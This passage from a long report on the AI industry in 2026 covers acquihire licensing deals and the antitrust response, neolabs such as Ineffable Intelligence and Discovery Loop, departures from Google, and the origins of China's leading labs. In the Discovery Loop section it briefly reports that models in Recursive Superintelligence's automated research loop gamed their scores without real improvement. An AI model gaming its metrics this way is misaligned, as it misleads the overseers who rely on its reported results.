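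The European gap is therefore different from the American one. In the US, whether a deal needs review depends mainly on its size and form, so a licence can avoid a review that a $650 million purchase would have required. The EU test is based mainly on sales, so even an outright purchase of a start-up can avoid review. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, notes that at least two of the companies involved normally need more than €250 million each in EU-wide sales. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models with annual revenue of only $150 million. An EU court was due to rule in December 2026 on Nvidia's challenge to an earlier review of a small company, Run:ai. The ruling should clarify when the Commission can review deals below its thresholds.

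By early December 2026, American agencies had asked questions about most of the five deals but had not announced a case against any of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into Inflection and an informal inquiry into Adept in 2024. The Justice Department was looking into Character.AI by May 2025.

Regulators remained interested in these deals after the change of administration. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine them to make sure they were not a way around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In March, the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

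If that is right, the agencies may not need a new law. Under an existing regulation, they must disregard any device that companies use to avoid reporting a merger and look at the substance of the deal. Proving that a deal was structured for that purpose is difficult, because a buyer can nearly always say that it wanted only the people, and in some cases this will be true.

The agencies seem to doubt that the present rules are enough. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued with the Justice Department, asks whether the reporting rules should cover these deals and some non-exclusive licences. It describes arrangements that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) expected a new rule to need at least nine months to take effect. Comments closed in late May, so a new rule was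 unlikely before 2027. The rule could also fail in court, since a federal judge in Texas threw out the FTC's previous revision of the reporting form in February.

The most important test of these deals so far is Nvidia's agreement with Groq, which designed chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and several other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while the senators' letter gives it as $20 billion. The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia says the deal rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

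Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains why the case would be hard to win. Merger law mostly concerns who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence does not change who controls Groq. Groq still exists, though it may no longer be able to compete as it did. Investigators could seek fines but are unlikely to undo the deal. In 2025 the maximum penalty for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year. That is about a tenth of a percent of the deal's price and would do little to discourage other buyers.

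### Removing rivals or rescuing founders

Warren and her colleagues regard the deals as disguised mergers that let the largest companies absorb the people who might have competed with them. The FTC made a similar point in its request for comments, about deals that eliminate a competitor without a reported merger. Andreas Mundt, the president of the Bundeskartellamt, described the deals as a way to transfer a start-up's competitive potential to the buyer.

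The other view is that these start-ups had little competitive potential left. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each set out to train their own large models with a few hundred million dollars, or about $1.5 billion in Inflection's case. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could spend many times that every year. On this view, the licensing deals let the founders continue their work at a company that could pay for it, while investors got some or all of their money back.

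The evidence favours the view that the Inflection deal was a rescue. The CMA had internal documents from both companies and interviewed competitors and potential customers. It also had no obvious reason to play down the harm, since it had just stretched its jurisdiction to take the case. But its conclusion was about Inflection as it was in early 2024. Anthropic also depended on much larger backers then, and few people would have predicted its 2026 revenue. An authority that looks at a start-up's present users will tend to miss the occasional weak company that would have become strong.

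Adept's statement about fundraising supports the same conclusion, though a company that has just lost its founders will naturally call the change sensible. Character.AI's case is less clear. It had a popular product and, in Shazeer, one of the world's most respected model designers, and investors were giving large sums to people with much less. Shazeer could probably have raised another billion dollars in 2024, but he would have needed several billion more to keep up with larger competitors. Google's deal removed one of the few start-ups that might have kept up.

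Neither view fits the 2025 deals very well. Windsurf built a product largely on other companies' models, and Scale sold data. Neither company was close to becoming a frontier lab, so their loss did not reduce the number of labs. The harm, if there was any, fell on other labs. Google kept OpenAI from getting Windsurf's research team, although OpenAI's deal had apparently collapsed first. Meta made Scale, an important supplier, unusable for its competitors. Merger reviews that count a start-up's users would probably have missed both effects.

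These deals might also hurt researchers. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* cites work by the economist Heski Bar-Isaac and colleagues on companies that take over start-ups to gain power over specialised workers. A buyer that removes a rival employer can later pay those workers less. The EU's draft merger guidelines of 2026 would let the Commission object to a merger on these grounds, according to BLOMSTEIN's *Draft Merger Guidelines Out*. There is little sign of this effect so far among top AI researchers, whose pay rose enormously in the same years. The risk could be greater for the less famous staff who stayed at Windsurf and Scale, whose bargaining position suddenly worsened.

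The deals may also have encouraged people to start new labs. Investors who expect Google or Microsoft to buy out a failing start-up for at least what they put in can afford to back more start-ups. This probably helps explain why investors gave Sutskever and Murati billions of dollars before either had a product, though nobody has shown it. The deals also make joining a start-up riskier for ordinary employees, because the founders can leave with the most valuable colleagues and much of the proceeds.

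A hire-and-license deal damages the start-up for longer than it keeps the researchers with the buyer. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI did not rebuild their research teams, but the researchers were still free to move because California law prevented Google and Meta from binding them with non-compete clauses. OpenAI could hire Shazeer in June 2026 without paying anyone for a licence.

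## New labs founded without a public quarrel

Shazeer left Google for a competitor in June 2026, but other well-known researchers left that year to start their own companies. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) counts these startups among the "neolabs", young AI companies that also include Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic founded many of the neolabs.

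The neolabs help test whether quarrels produce labs, because many of their founders had no known feud with their old employers. Google or its parent, Alphabet, even invested in two of the best-funded neolabs, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop. But some of these founders may have had quarrels that aren't public yet. Hagey and Jin published their account of Amodei's fights with Altman and Brockman about five years after he left OpenAI.

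### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees and had known Hassabis since university. He led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. When Silver left in January 2026, a DeepMind spokesperson called his contributions "invaluable" (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

Silver had been on sabbatical for some months and never went back. British company records show that his friend Geordie Rose, an entrepreneur, set up Ineffable in November 2025, two months before Silver became a director. Silver was therefore probably planning the company while DeepMind still employed him. Google does not seem to have objected, since it now supplies Ineffable's computing power.

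Silver told friends he wanted to get back to the "awe and wonder" of the hardest problems in AI. He also had a scientific reason to leave. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score and learns which actions score well. Developers of language models use it too, but only after the model has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, and often with people judging the answers. Silver thinks both steps tie a model to what people already know. AlphaGo once played a move against Lee that expert commentators took for a mistake, but it helped win the game. A person grading that move in training might well have marked it down.

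Ineffable plans to use no human data. The best precedent for this is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned Go only by playing against itself. Sequoia partners Huang and Lin report in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. By the Elo formula, a player 1,300 points ahead should lose only about one game in 1,800. Sequoia co-led Ineffable's first funding round, but the result is well established.

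It is much less certain that this approach will carry over to other subjects. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. A program meant to discover physics needs a simulated world that contains that physics, and someone has to decide what counts as success. Language models have also improved a great deal since Silver made his case against them in April 2025, partly through reinforcement learning, and he now has to show that starting without human knowledge is an advantage.

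LeCun had a similar disagreement with Meta about research, but nothing suggests that Silver's with DeepMind became personal. DeepMind had stopped organising itself around his approach but had not shut him out. He worked on AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, and was an author of the first Gemini paper.

Investors competed to fund David Silver as soon as he left DeepMind, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *DeepMind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. In April 2026 his lab, Ineffable, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5.1 billion, the largest seed round in European history. daily.dev's *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, lists Google, Nvidia and a British government fund among the investors.

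In September six people joined Ineffable as "cofounders". Constantin (2026) notes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the company was then ten months old and had no product. Four of the six came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II. Another of the six, Heather Gorham, had been a partner at one of Ineffable's first investors. A company can easily call a recruit a cofounder, and doing so probably helps it compete with richer employers. Within nine months of Silver's departure, DeepMind had also lost part of his team, with no sign of a fight.

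### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean had worked at Google for 27 years and was its chief scientist. On 5 August 2026 he announced that he was leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the same day, but a Google spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

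The company wants to automate research by having AI propose an experiment, run it, evaluate the result and use what it learned to choose the next one. In a thread reprinted by one of his lead investors, Dean said the company would start with machine learning research and be its own first customer (Jacobs and Dean, in *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*). Machine learning is a sensible place to start because a computer can run the whole experiment, whereas chemistry needs a laboratory.

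Another neolab, Recursive Superintelligence, had already published results from a loop of this kind. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its system achieved the best scores so far on three small benchmarks, including an 18% improvement in the processing time of basic chip calculations. But the models also found ways to score well without improving anything, and the company had to change its measurements. Anthropic's Jack Clark asked whether such a loop would still work where goals are vaguer and results take longer to check. Discovery Loop will face the same problem when it moves on to science and engineering.

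Discovery Loop closed a $1.2 billion seed round in December. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, says Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round and that the other investors included Alphabet and more than 200 individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun both invested. By then the company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. Dean wrote that his staff were at least ten times as productive as people he had seen elsewhere, but didn't say which metrics he used. So far the company has shared early results with only a few other companies.

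Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in the weeks before he left (GeekWire, *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*). The closest he came to publicly criticizing Google was telling the New York Times that a team outside a public company can make choices that aren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). A DeepMind safety researcher who resigned in June over Google's Pentagon contract had tried to enlist Dean as an ally, but there is no evidence that Dean left for that reason.

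Google has stayed on good terms with him. Besides investing in Discovery Loop, it will supply the company's computing for at least the first year and work with it on research into machine-learning systems. This also benefits Google, which keeps a share in work it would otherwise have lost.

### Periodic Labs, Reflection AI and Mirendil

Three other companies show how much the founders' plans vary.

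| Company | Founders' last employer | Stated reason for leaving | Money raised | General models or a narrower field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI (William Fedus) and Google DeepMind (Ekin Dogus Cubuk) | To apply AI to physics and materials | $300 million seed round in 2025 | Narrower: AI for physical science |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind (Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou) | To build superintelligence | More than $2 billion by late 2025 | General, with openly available models |
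| Mirendil | Anthropic | To speed up scientific research | Reportedly sought about $175 million in early 2026 | Narrower: AI for research |

The founders' stated reasons are all about what they wanted to build. This is weak evidence that everyone was happy, because founders trying to raise money gain little by telling investors about a bad relationship with a former boss. The choice of field is better evidence. Fedus had helped run research on OpenAI's language models and chose to work on physical science instead of building a rival to ChatGPT. Periodic Labs does not seem to have been founded as an alternative to OpenAI, as Musk's xAI explicitly was.

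Laskin and Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024, well before its worst year. Antonoglou had worked with Silver on AlphaGo, so some of the people behind DeepMind's early successes were already leaving.

### Why people left Google in 2026

Google's AI division lost an unusual number of prominent people in 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. The 2023 figure may be somewhat inflated, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain that quarter and Zeki may have counted some of Brain's staff as new hires.

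Most of these people joined existing labs instead of starting something new. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

The clearest complaint inside Google was that it had fallen behind. It had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but by August the model had missed three deadlines. One engineer told Nolan that Google had spent the summer of 2025 defending its search business and competing with ChatGPT, and had neglected coding. The engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Another said Google usually responds to a failing project with a huge reorganisation, and thought the lab's troubles might have sped up some of the August 2026 changes.

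Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, so the complaints describe a bad year rather than a permanent decline. They also come from a handful of unnamed people at a company with thousands of researchers. Some outside critics had interests of their own. Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer, wrote that it was "so over" for the company, but he had co-founded Core Automation, a neolab recruiting the same kind of staff.

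Longer-serving employees had a different grievance. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then found themselves building products for Google. In 2025 DeepMind also introduced a stricter review of publications and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. The restrictions matter to researchers whose reputations depend on what they publish, and they gave Silver's generation a reason to leave that was unrelated to any particular manager.

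John Jumper's move to Anthropic in June is harder to explain, and he gave no public reason for it. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Anthropic's shares could have made him far richer once the company went public. Kahn, who has interviewed him many times, doubts money was the main reason and thinks Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity. Anthropic was planning more work in biology, while science seemed to have become less of a priority at DeepMind. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. They may have seen the same opportunity, or Anthropic may have made all three generous offers.

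Google's own account is much calmer. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains Pichai's and Hassabis's August messages to staff, presents the change of leadership as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI and science. Pichai wrote that they had discussed such a role for a long time. He admitted that Google had to "accelerate" and had areas to improve, but neither man mentioned the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro or the departures of Shazeer and Jumper. A spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies, which is true but doesn't explain why so many more people began leaving Google.

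Hiring by other labs partly explains the departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, OpenAI nearly six, and Meta only three. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares before going public, and the prospect of sudden wealth probably drew many people to them. But a lab that is growing quickly will also have a higher ratio because it hires more people, and Anthropic's research staff has been growing at about 152% a year. Mirendil's founders still left Anthropic, so a lab can lose people who want to start their own even when it isn't in trouble.

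Frustration with Google and better alternatives elsewhere probably both contributed to the departures, with the alternatives probably mattering more. Google had been bureaucratic for years without losing people at this rate. Shazeer reportedly complained about the bureaucracy in an anonymous memo before he first left in 2021. By 2026 the same frustrations led to more departures because staff had better alternatives. Staff did disagree with Google over its priorities, pace and military work, but apart from the protests over the Pentagon contract, this was mostly ordinary dissatisfaction with a large employer, unlike Amodei's refusal to work with Brockman.

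### Raising a billion dollars on a name

Ineffable and Discovery Loop each raised more than a billion dollars without a product. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* calls the firm's investment in Ineffable "the ultimate people bet", because it depends on Silver finding something that nobody can yet fully describe. Such pages are good evidence of what investors thought they were buying, even though investors write them partly to flatter the founders they have backed, because an investor would presumably have mentioned a working product if there were one.

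Even a small chance of success could justify the bet. Reuters expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, roughly 300 times Ineffable's valuation. If a neolab had a one in 300 chance of becoming that valuable, an investor who bought shares at Ineffable's price would break even on average. This ignores the wait and the new shares the company would have to sell to later investors. If those sales cut the early investors' stake to a quarter of its original size, the necessary chance would be about one in 75. That is still low enough for a venture capital fund, which expects most of its companies to fail. Nobody knows whether Silver's chances are one in 10 or one in 10,000, and his record is almost the only evidence available.

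A founder's reputation also helps a lab hire people, which is part of what the investors are paying for. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within a day of its launch, and Dean's team held more than 400 interviews before it had an office. The team had shown its slides to Radical Ventures only a few weeks before the announcement.

Investors have some protection if the research fails. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* suggests that large technology companies could buy promising start-ups that run short of resources, and the hire-and-license deals of 2024 and 2025 had already shown investors how they might get their money out. Ineffable also chose Google, one of its investors, as its preferred cloud provider, so some of the $1.1 billion will come back to Google as revenue whatever happens to Ineffable.

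### The cost of compute

A billion dollars is a lot for a company of 43 people, but it would not fund a frontier lab for long. In November 2025 Axios reported that training one frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could soon cost close to $1 billion. Either seed round would pay for only a few attempts at the 2025 cost. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, $1.2 billion would have lasted less than three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic needs much of its compute to serve customers, which a lab without a product doesn't have.

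Rental prices give a better idea of what the neolabs can afford. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $8,400 a month for each Nvidia chip. At that price, Ineffable's entire seed round would rent about 11,000 chips for a year, a twentieth of the number in Colossus 1, with nothing left for salaries. Ineffable may have better terms, but rejecting language models won't make its research cheap. *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), the two companies' joint announcement, explains that a system that learns from experience must generate and evaluate that experience as it goes, which takes enormous amounts of computing.

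Discovery Loop has the same problem. Radical Ventures, its co-lead investor, expects the work to require state-of-the-art models on the largest computing systems. Google has promised the computing for at least a year, but after that Dean may have to pay the market price or give up more of the company. Both labs can probably raise a second round on reputation, as Sutskever did. Eventually, though, they will need either results good enough to justify billions of dollars a year or customers who pay for the computing.

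None of these five companies competes at the frontier as of December 2026. Periodic Labs and Mirendil work in narrower fields, and Discovery Loop is only four months old. Ineffable had no product in September and is trying to replace the method behind frontier models, so it may have nothing comparable to show for years. Reflection comes closest to competing directly because it wants to build general models that anyone can download, but the best models of that kind are still Chinese. In August the head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis said that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs ranked ahead of Google's best. The youngest of the four Western developers was xAI, founded in 2023.

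## How China's leading labs came about

China also has many labs that build general-purpose models, but founder disputes had little to do with how they began. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, Zhipu out of a university, MiniMax out of an older AI company and Qwen out of the research arm of Alibaba, the internet group. The founder of Moonshot AI was already running another start-up when Moonshot began. Moonshot and Qwen have both had serious disputes, but only after they were already operating.

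### Where the five labs began

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is the oldest of China's leading labs. Researchers from Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering laboratory in Beijing founded it in 2019, when few investors cared about language models. Alibaba, Tencent and funds belonging to several Chinese cities later invested.

Yan Junjie left SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition, and founded MiniMax at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Like Anthropic, MiniMax is a spin-off, but nothing public suggests that Yan had fallen out with SenseTime. The game developer miHoYo was an early backer.

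Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. When Liang started DeepSeek in 2023, he already had the money and the compute, so he didn't need outside investors until 2026. Hassabis, by contrast, had sold DeepMind partly to escape fundraising.

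Yang Zhilin started Moonshot in March 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. He had worked at Google and Meta and co-founded Recurrent AI, which makes AI tools for marketing and customer service. He and his two Recurrent co-founders came from the same Tsinghua laboratory as Zhipu, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration*. Less than a year after Moonshot started, Alibaba led a funding round of more than $1 billion for the company (TechNode, 2024).

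Alibaba was building its own models at the same time. In late 2022 it moved its language and vision researchers into its cloud division to form Tongyi Lab, which launched Qwen in April 2023, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). Lin Junyang, who had studied English and linguistics, became Qwen's technical lead.

### The investors' claim over Moonshot

In November 2024, five of Recurrent AI's seven investors took Yang and Moonshot's chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, to arbitration in Hong Kong. They alleged that the two founders had raised money and set up Moonshot before getting the waivers they needed from Recurrent's investors.

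*GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) gives the investors' side, as told by Allen Zhu, a partner at one of the five firms. Zhu said that Moonshot had been a project inside Recurrent for over two years and that Recurrent's investors had received only 9.5% of it. He was angriest with Zhang Yutong, a former partner at his firm who sat on Recurrent's board. He accused her of hiding a 14% stake in Moonshot, which he said might invalidate the board's approval of the spin-off. Yang replied that Zhang had earned the shares through her long work for the company, and Moonshot's lawyers said the claim had no legal or factual basis.

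Zhu stood to benefit if Moonshot's origins were dated early, because Recurrent's investors would then be entitled to a larger share of the company. TechNode reports that some of them objected only after Alibaba's investment had raised Moonshot's value. Musk's case against OpenAI is similar, since he was also an early funder who complained after other people had built something valuable. But Musk and the OpenAI founders had fought over who would control AGI, while the Recurrent investors apparently only wanted a larger share.

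By February 2025 Yang had offered to give up some shares, but not enough to satisfy the investors, and the arbitrators had been appointed (TechNode, 2025). Arbitration in Hong Kong is normally confidential, and neither side seems to have announced a result. Moonshot will probably have to disclose any large outstanding claim when it lists its shares.

Zhang Yutong had reportedly left Zhu's firm by April 2024, months before the claim. She cited her career plans, while Zhu said the firm had dismissed her for hiding her stake. Moonshot still raised money, and its valuation rose from about $3 billion when the claim began to $50 billion in September 2026.

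### The departures from Qwen

Alibaba lost its first important Qwen researcher in 2024, when Zhou Chang left for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for several times his pay. More than ten colleagues reportedly went with him. Alibaba then began arbitration against him for breaking a non-compete agreement, according to TechNode (2024). Chinese employers can enforce such agreements for up to two years if they compensate the employee, an option OpenAI did not have when Amodei's group left.

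Lin's resignation in March 2026 was a bigger shock. Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that Lin had been trying since 2025 to bring the language, image, video and code teams together. Alibaba instead planned to split Qwen into separate groups for tasks such as pre-training and image generation, and to merge these with other teams. Several colleagues resigned with Lin. One wrote that "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting the slogan OpenAI's staff had used when the board fired Altman.

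Reports also give other explanations for his exit. In *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, an insider told Yicai that Alibaba has teams compete on the same project and that Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a well-known AI researcher it hired in 2025. 凤凰网's *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Bloomberg report, links the departure to doubts within Alibaba about releasing models openly, which Lin had always favoured.

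The reorganisation is the best-supported cause, because Alibaba's managers admitted at a meeting with staff that they had communicated badly about it. They denied that internal politics was involved. Staff also asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba's cloud while Qwen's researchers did not have enough. Zhou Jingren, who runs Tongyi Lab, conceded that the team had long worked with limited resources.

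One investor predicted that Qwen would lose six months to a year if the whole group left. Alibaba set up a new body to direct resources from across the company to its models, Li (2026) reported in China Daily, and put a former Google DeepMind researcher in charge of Qwen's post-training. The departures may have slowed Qwen, but by August Alibaba had released Qwen 3.8-Max, its largest and most capable model up to then, and was letting developers customise it.

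They also led to a new lab, Pragmatik Labs, which Lin announced in Shanghai that month. It had reportedly raised money at a valuation of $2 billion before it had a public name, with $100 million each from the venture firms HSG and Gaorong and $20 million from Tencent (投资界's *今年最火90后* (2026)). Pragmatik is the closest Chinese parallel to Anthropic, but it is working on agents that operate software and machines, and it has yet to show that it can compete with Qwen. It also came after the five labs were well established, so it cannot explain why China already had so many labs.

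### What started labs instead

The large technology groups each wanted their own model. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) describes a price war between ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu in May 2024. A cloud company has good reason to cut prices even if the model earns little, since customers who use the model may also rent the company's computers. Alibaba gives many Qwen models away partly for that reason.

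Alibaba and Tencent also finance their competitors. Alibaba backed Moonshot while building Qwen, and Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Pragmatik while developing its own models. They probably did so for the same reasons Google and Amazon backed Anthropic, to hedge against their own models failing and to gain a customer for their clouds.

Government money has become important too. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) notes that Lin thanked a fund worth 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), which Shanghai's government finances entirely. The fund has a 15-year horizon, longer than most venture capital funds allow. State investors also supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) that DeepSeek reportedly raised in October 2026, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. That share, over $4 billion, came three years after Liang started the lab,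 so it helps explain DeepSeek's growth but not its founding.

China's leading labs drew their people from universities. One Tsinghua laboratory trained the founders of both Zhipu and Recurrent AI, and so contributed to two of the five labs without anyone leaving a company over a dispute.

Open release made it cheaper for labs to catch up, because a lab that publishes a model's weights and explains how it trained the model saves its competitors many failed experiments. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, used a design very close to that of DeepSeek's V3. By January 2026, developers had made more than 200,000 variants of Qwen models. But labs that use a free design still have to pay for chips. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and demand for it strained the company's computing capacity.

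Chinese labs may have caught up partly by less legitimate means. American officials have been scrutinising Moonshot over alleged misuse of others' technology, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). xAI also borrowed from OpenAI's models, so the practice is not limited to China.

### Who leads and how investors get out

DeepSeek probably had the highest reported valuation of the start-ups in late 2026. Its first outside funding round, in June, raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). According to Dina (2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*), Liang put in enough of the money himself to keep control, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside backers. A round in October valued DeepSeek at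 615.5 billion yuan, or about $92 billion.

Zhipu's value has swung much more. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, put its market value at over HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) in June. By early September it had fallen to $66 billion. Both companies had sold only a small part of their shares, so fairly little trading could move their prices a lot.

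The lead in capability among Chinese labs keeps changing. In June Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came second to Anthropic's Fable 5 on a ranking of models that build web pages. In July Moonshot said Kimi K3 was better overall than every model except Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (ChinaTechNews's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026)). That was the company's own ranking, but in August the head of Artificial Analysis placed "one or two" Chinese labs ahead of Google, and Moonshot was probably one of them.

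The Chinese labs' sales are tiny compared with the American labs'. Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025, a little over $100 million, and MiniMax had 543 million yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱与MiniMax港股上市后回归A股，中国大模型双雄会师科创板* (2026). Even DeepSeek's record October funding round would have covered only eight or nine months of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the second quarter of 2026.

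They therefore keep asking investors for more money. In July Zhipu sought another HK$31.4 billion (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*) and MiniMax HK$16 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). Both are also preparing to list in mainland China. Moonshot has filed confidentially in Hong Kong and expects to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson (2026, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*).

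Investors have few other ways to sell their stakes. After Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, was reversed, several start-ups considered giving up their offshore holding companies. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that China's securities regulator had signalled it was less likely to approve listings by companies incorporated abroad. Moonshot began dismantling its offshore structure in May. An American company would now find it hard to absorb a leading Chinese lab the way Microsoft absorbed most of Inflection, which may help keep more labs independent.

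None of the five labs had merged with another by early December 2026, but other entrants fell behind the frontier. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, stopped training the largest models in early 2025, and Baichuan turned to medicine.

### What the comparison can support

If so many labs arose in China without a chain of feuds, then an industry can have many labs without one. This does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would exist without the quarrels behind them.

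The Chinese evidence is also thinner. No Chinese case has produced a court record like the one from Musk's lawsuit. Reports about Qwen rely on unnamed insiders, and the Moonshot arbitration is private. Yan may have had a bitter argument at SenseTime that nobody has described. Even in the United States, where former employees talk to reporters fairly freely, the details of Amodei's fights with Brockman took more than five years to come out.

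Chinese labs also have some protection from foreign competition, which leaves room for more local developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in mainland China, and companies there need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. But protection explains less about MiniMax, which earns over 70% of its revenue abroad, or Moonshot, which has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer Kimi on their clouds. American chip controls also make compute harder to get, which should have reduced the number of labs.

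China's labs did not develop independently of the Western ones. Yang Zhilin started Moonshot after investors had seen from ChatGPT what a language model could do. Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, largely because they distrusted Google. Chinese founders did not need a dispute of their own to start labs, but they may have benefited from the one between OpenAI's founders and Google.

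## Do personal conflicts explain the number of labs?

China's labs show that an industry can have many competitors without founder disputes. But several Western labs did grow out of such disputes, and people who follow the industry disagree about how much the disputes mattered.

Some observers emphasise personalities. After the verdict in *Musk v. Altman*, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the trial had shown how far AI's direction depends on a handful of people and "their personal rivalries" (*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures* (Kanetkar, 2024) quotes Noel Hurley, head of the start-up Literal Labs, as saying that many of the labs' founders "have been told they're brilliant, so they believe it". However, Kreps was talking about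 who shapes AI, and it doesn't follow that there would be fewer labs if those people got on.

Founders prefer to explain their disputes as matters of principle. In June 2026 Amodei asked why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026). The Decoder reports that he has also attributed his departure from OpenAI to lost trust in its leaders' sincerity rather than to technical disagreements. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* calls the industry's feuds a "clash of belief systems", but also quotes an analyst who saw "high-school level behavior".

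Investors tend to mention money when explaining the number of labs. Hurley thinks venture capitalists look for superstars and then inflate their reputations because this makes the investment easier to pass on to others. Kanetkar reports that developers of general-purpose models raised $22.9 billion in venture capital from January to autumn 2024, compared with $18.4 billion in all of 2023.

Economists who study spin-offs mostly treat such quarrels as disagreements about strategy. Their theory is useful here because it specifies when a disagreement should produce a new company.

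### When a disagreement is worth leaving over

Two economists, Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, consider a firm that must choose a strategy, x. Nobody knows the best strategy, θ, and the firm loses value with the square of its distance from it:

v = A − (θ − x)²

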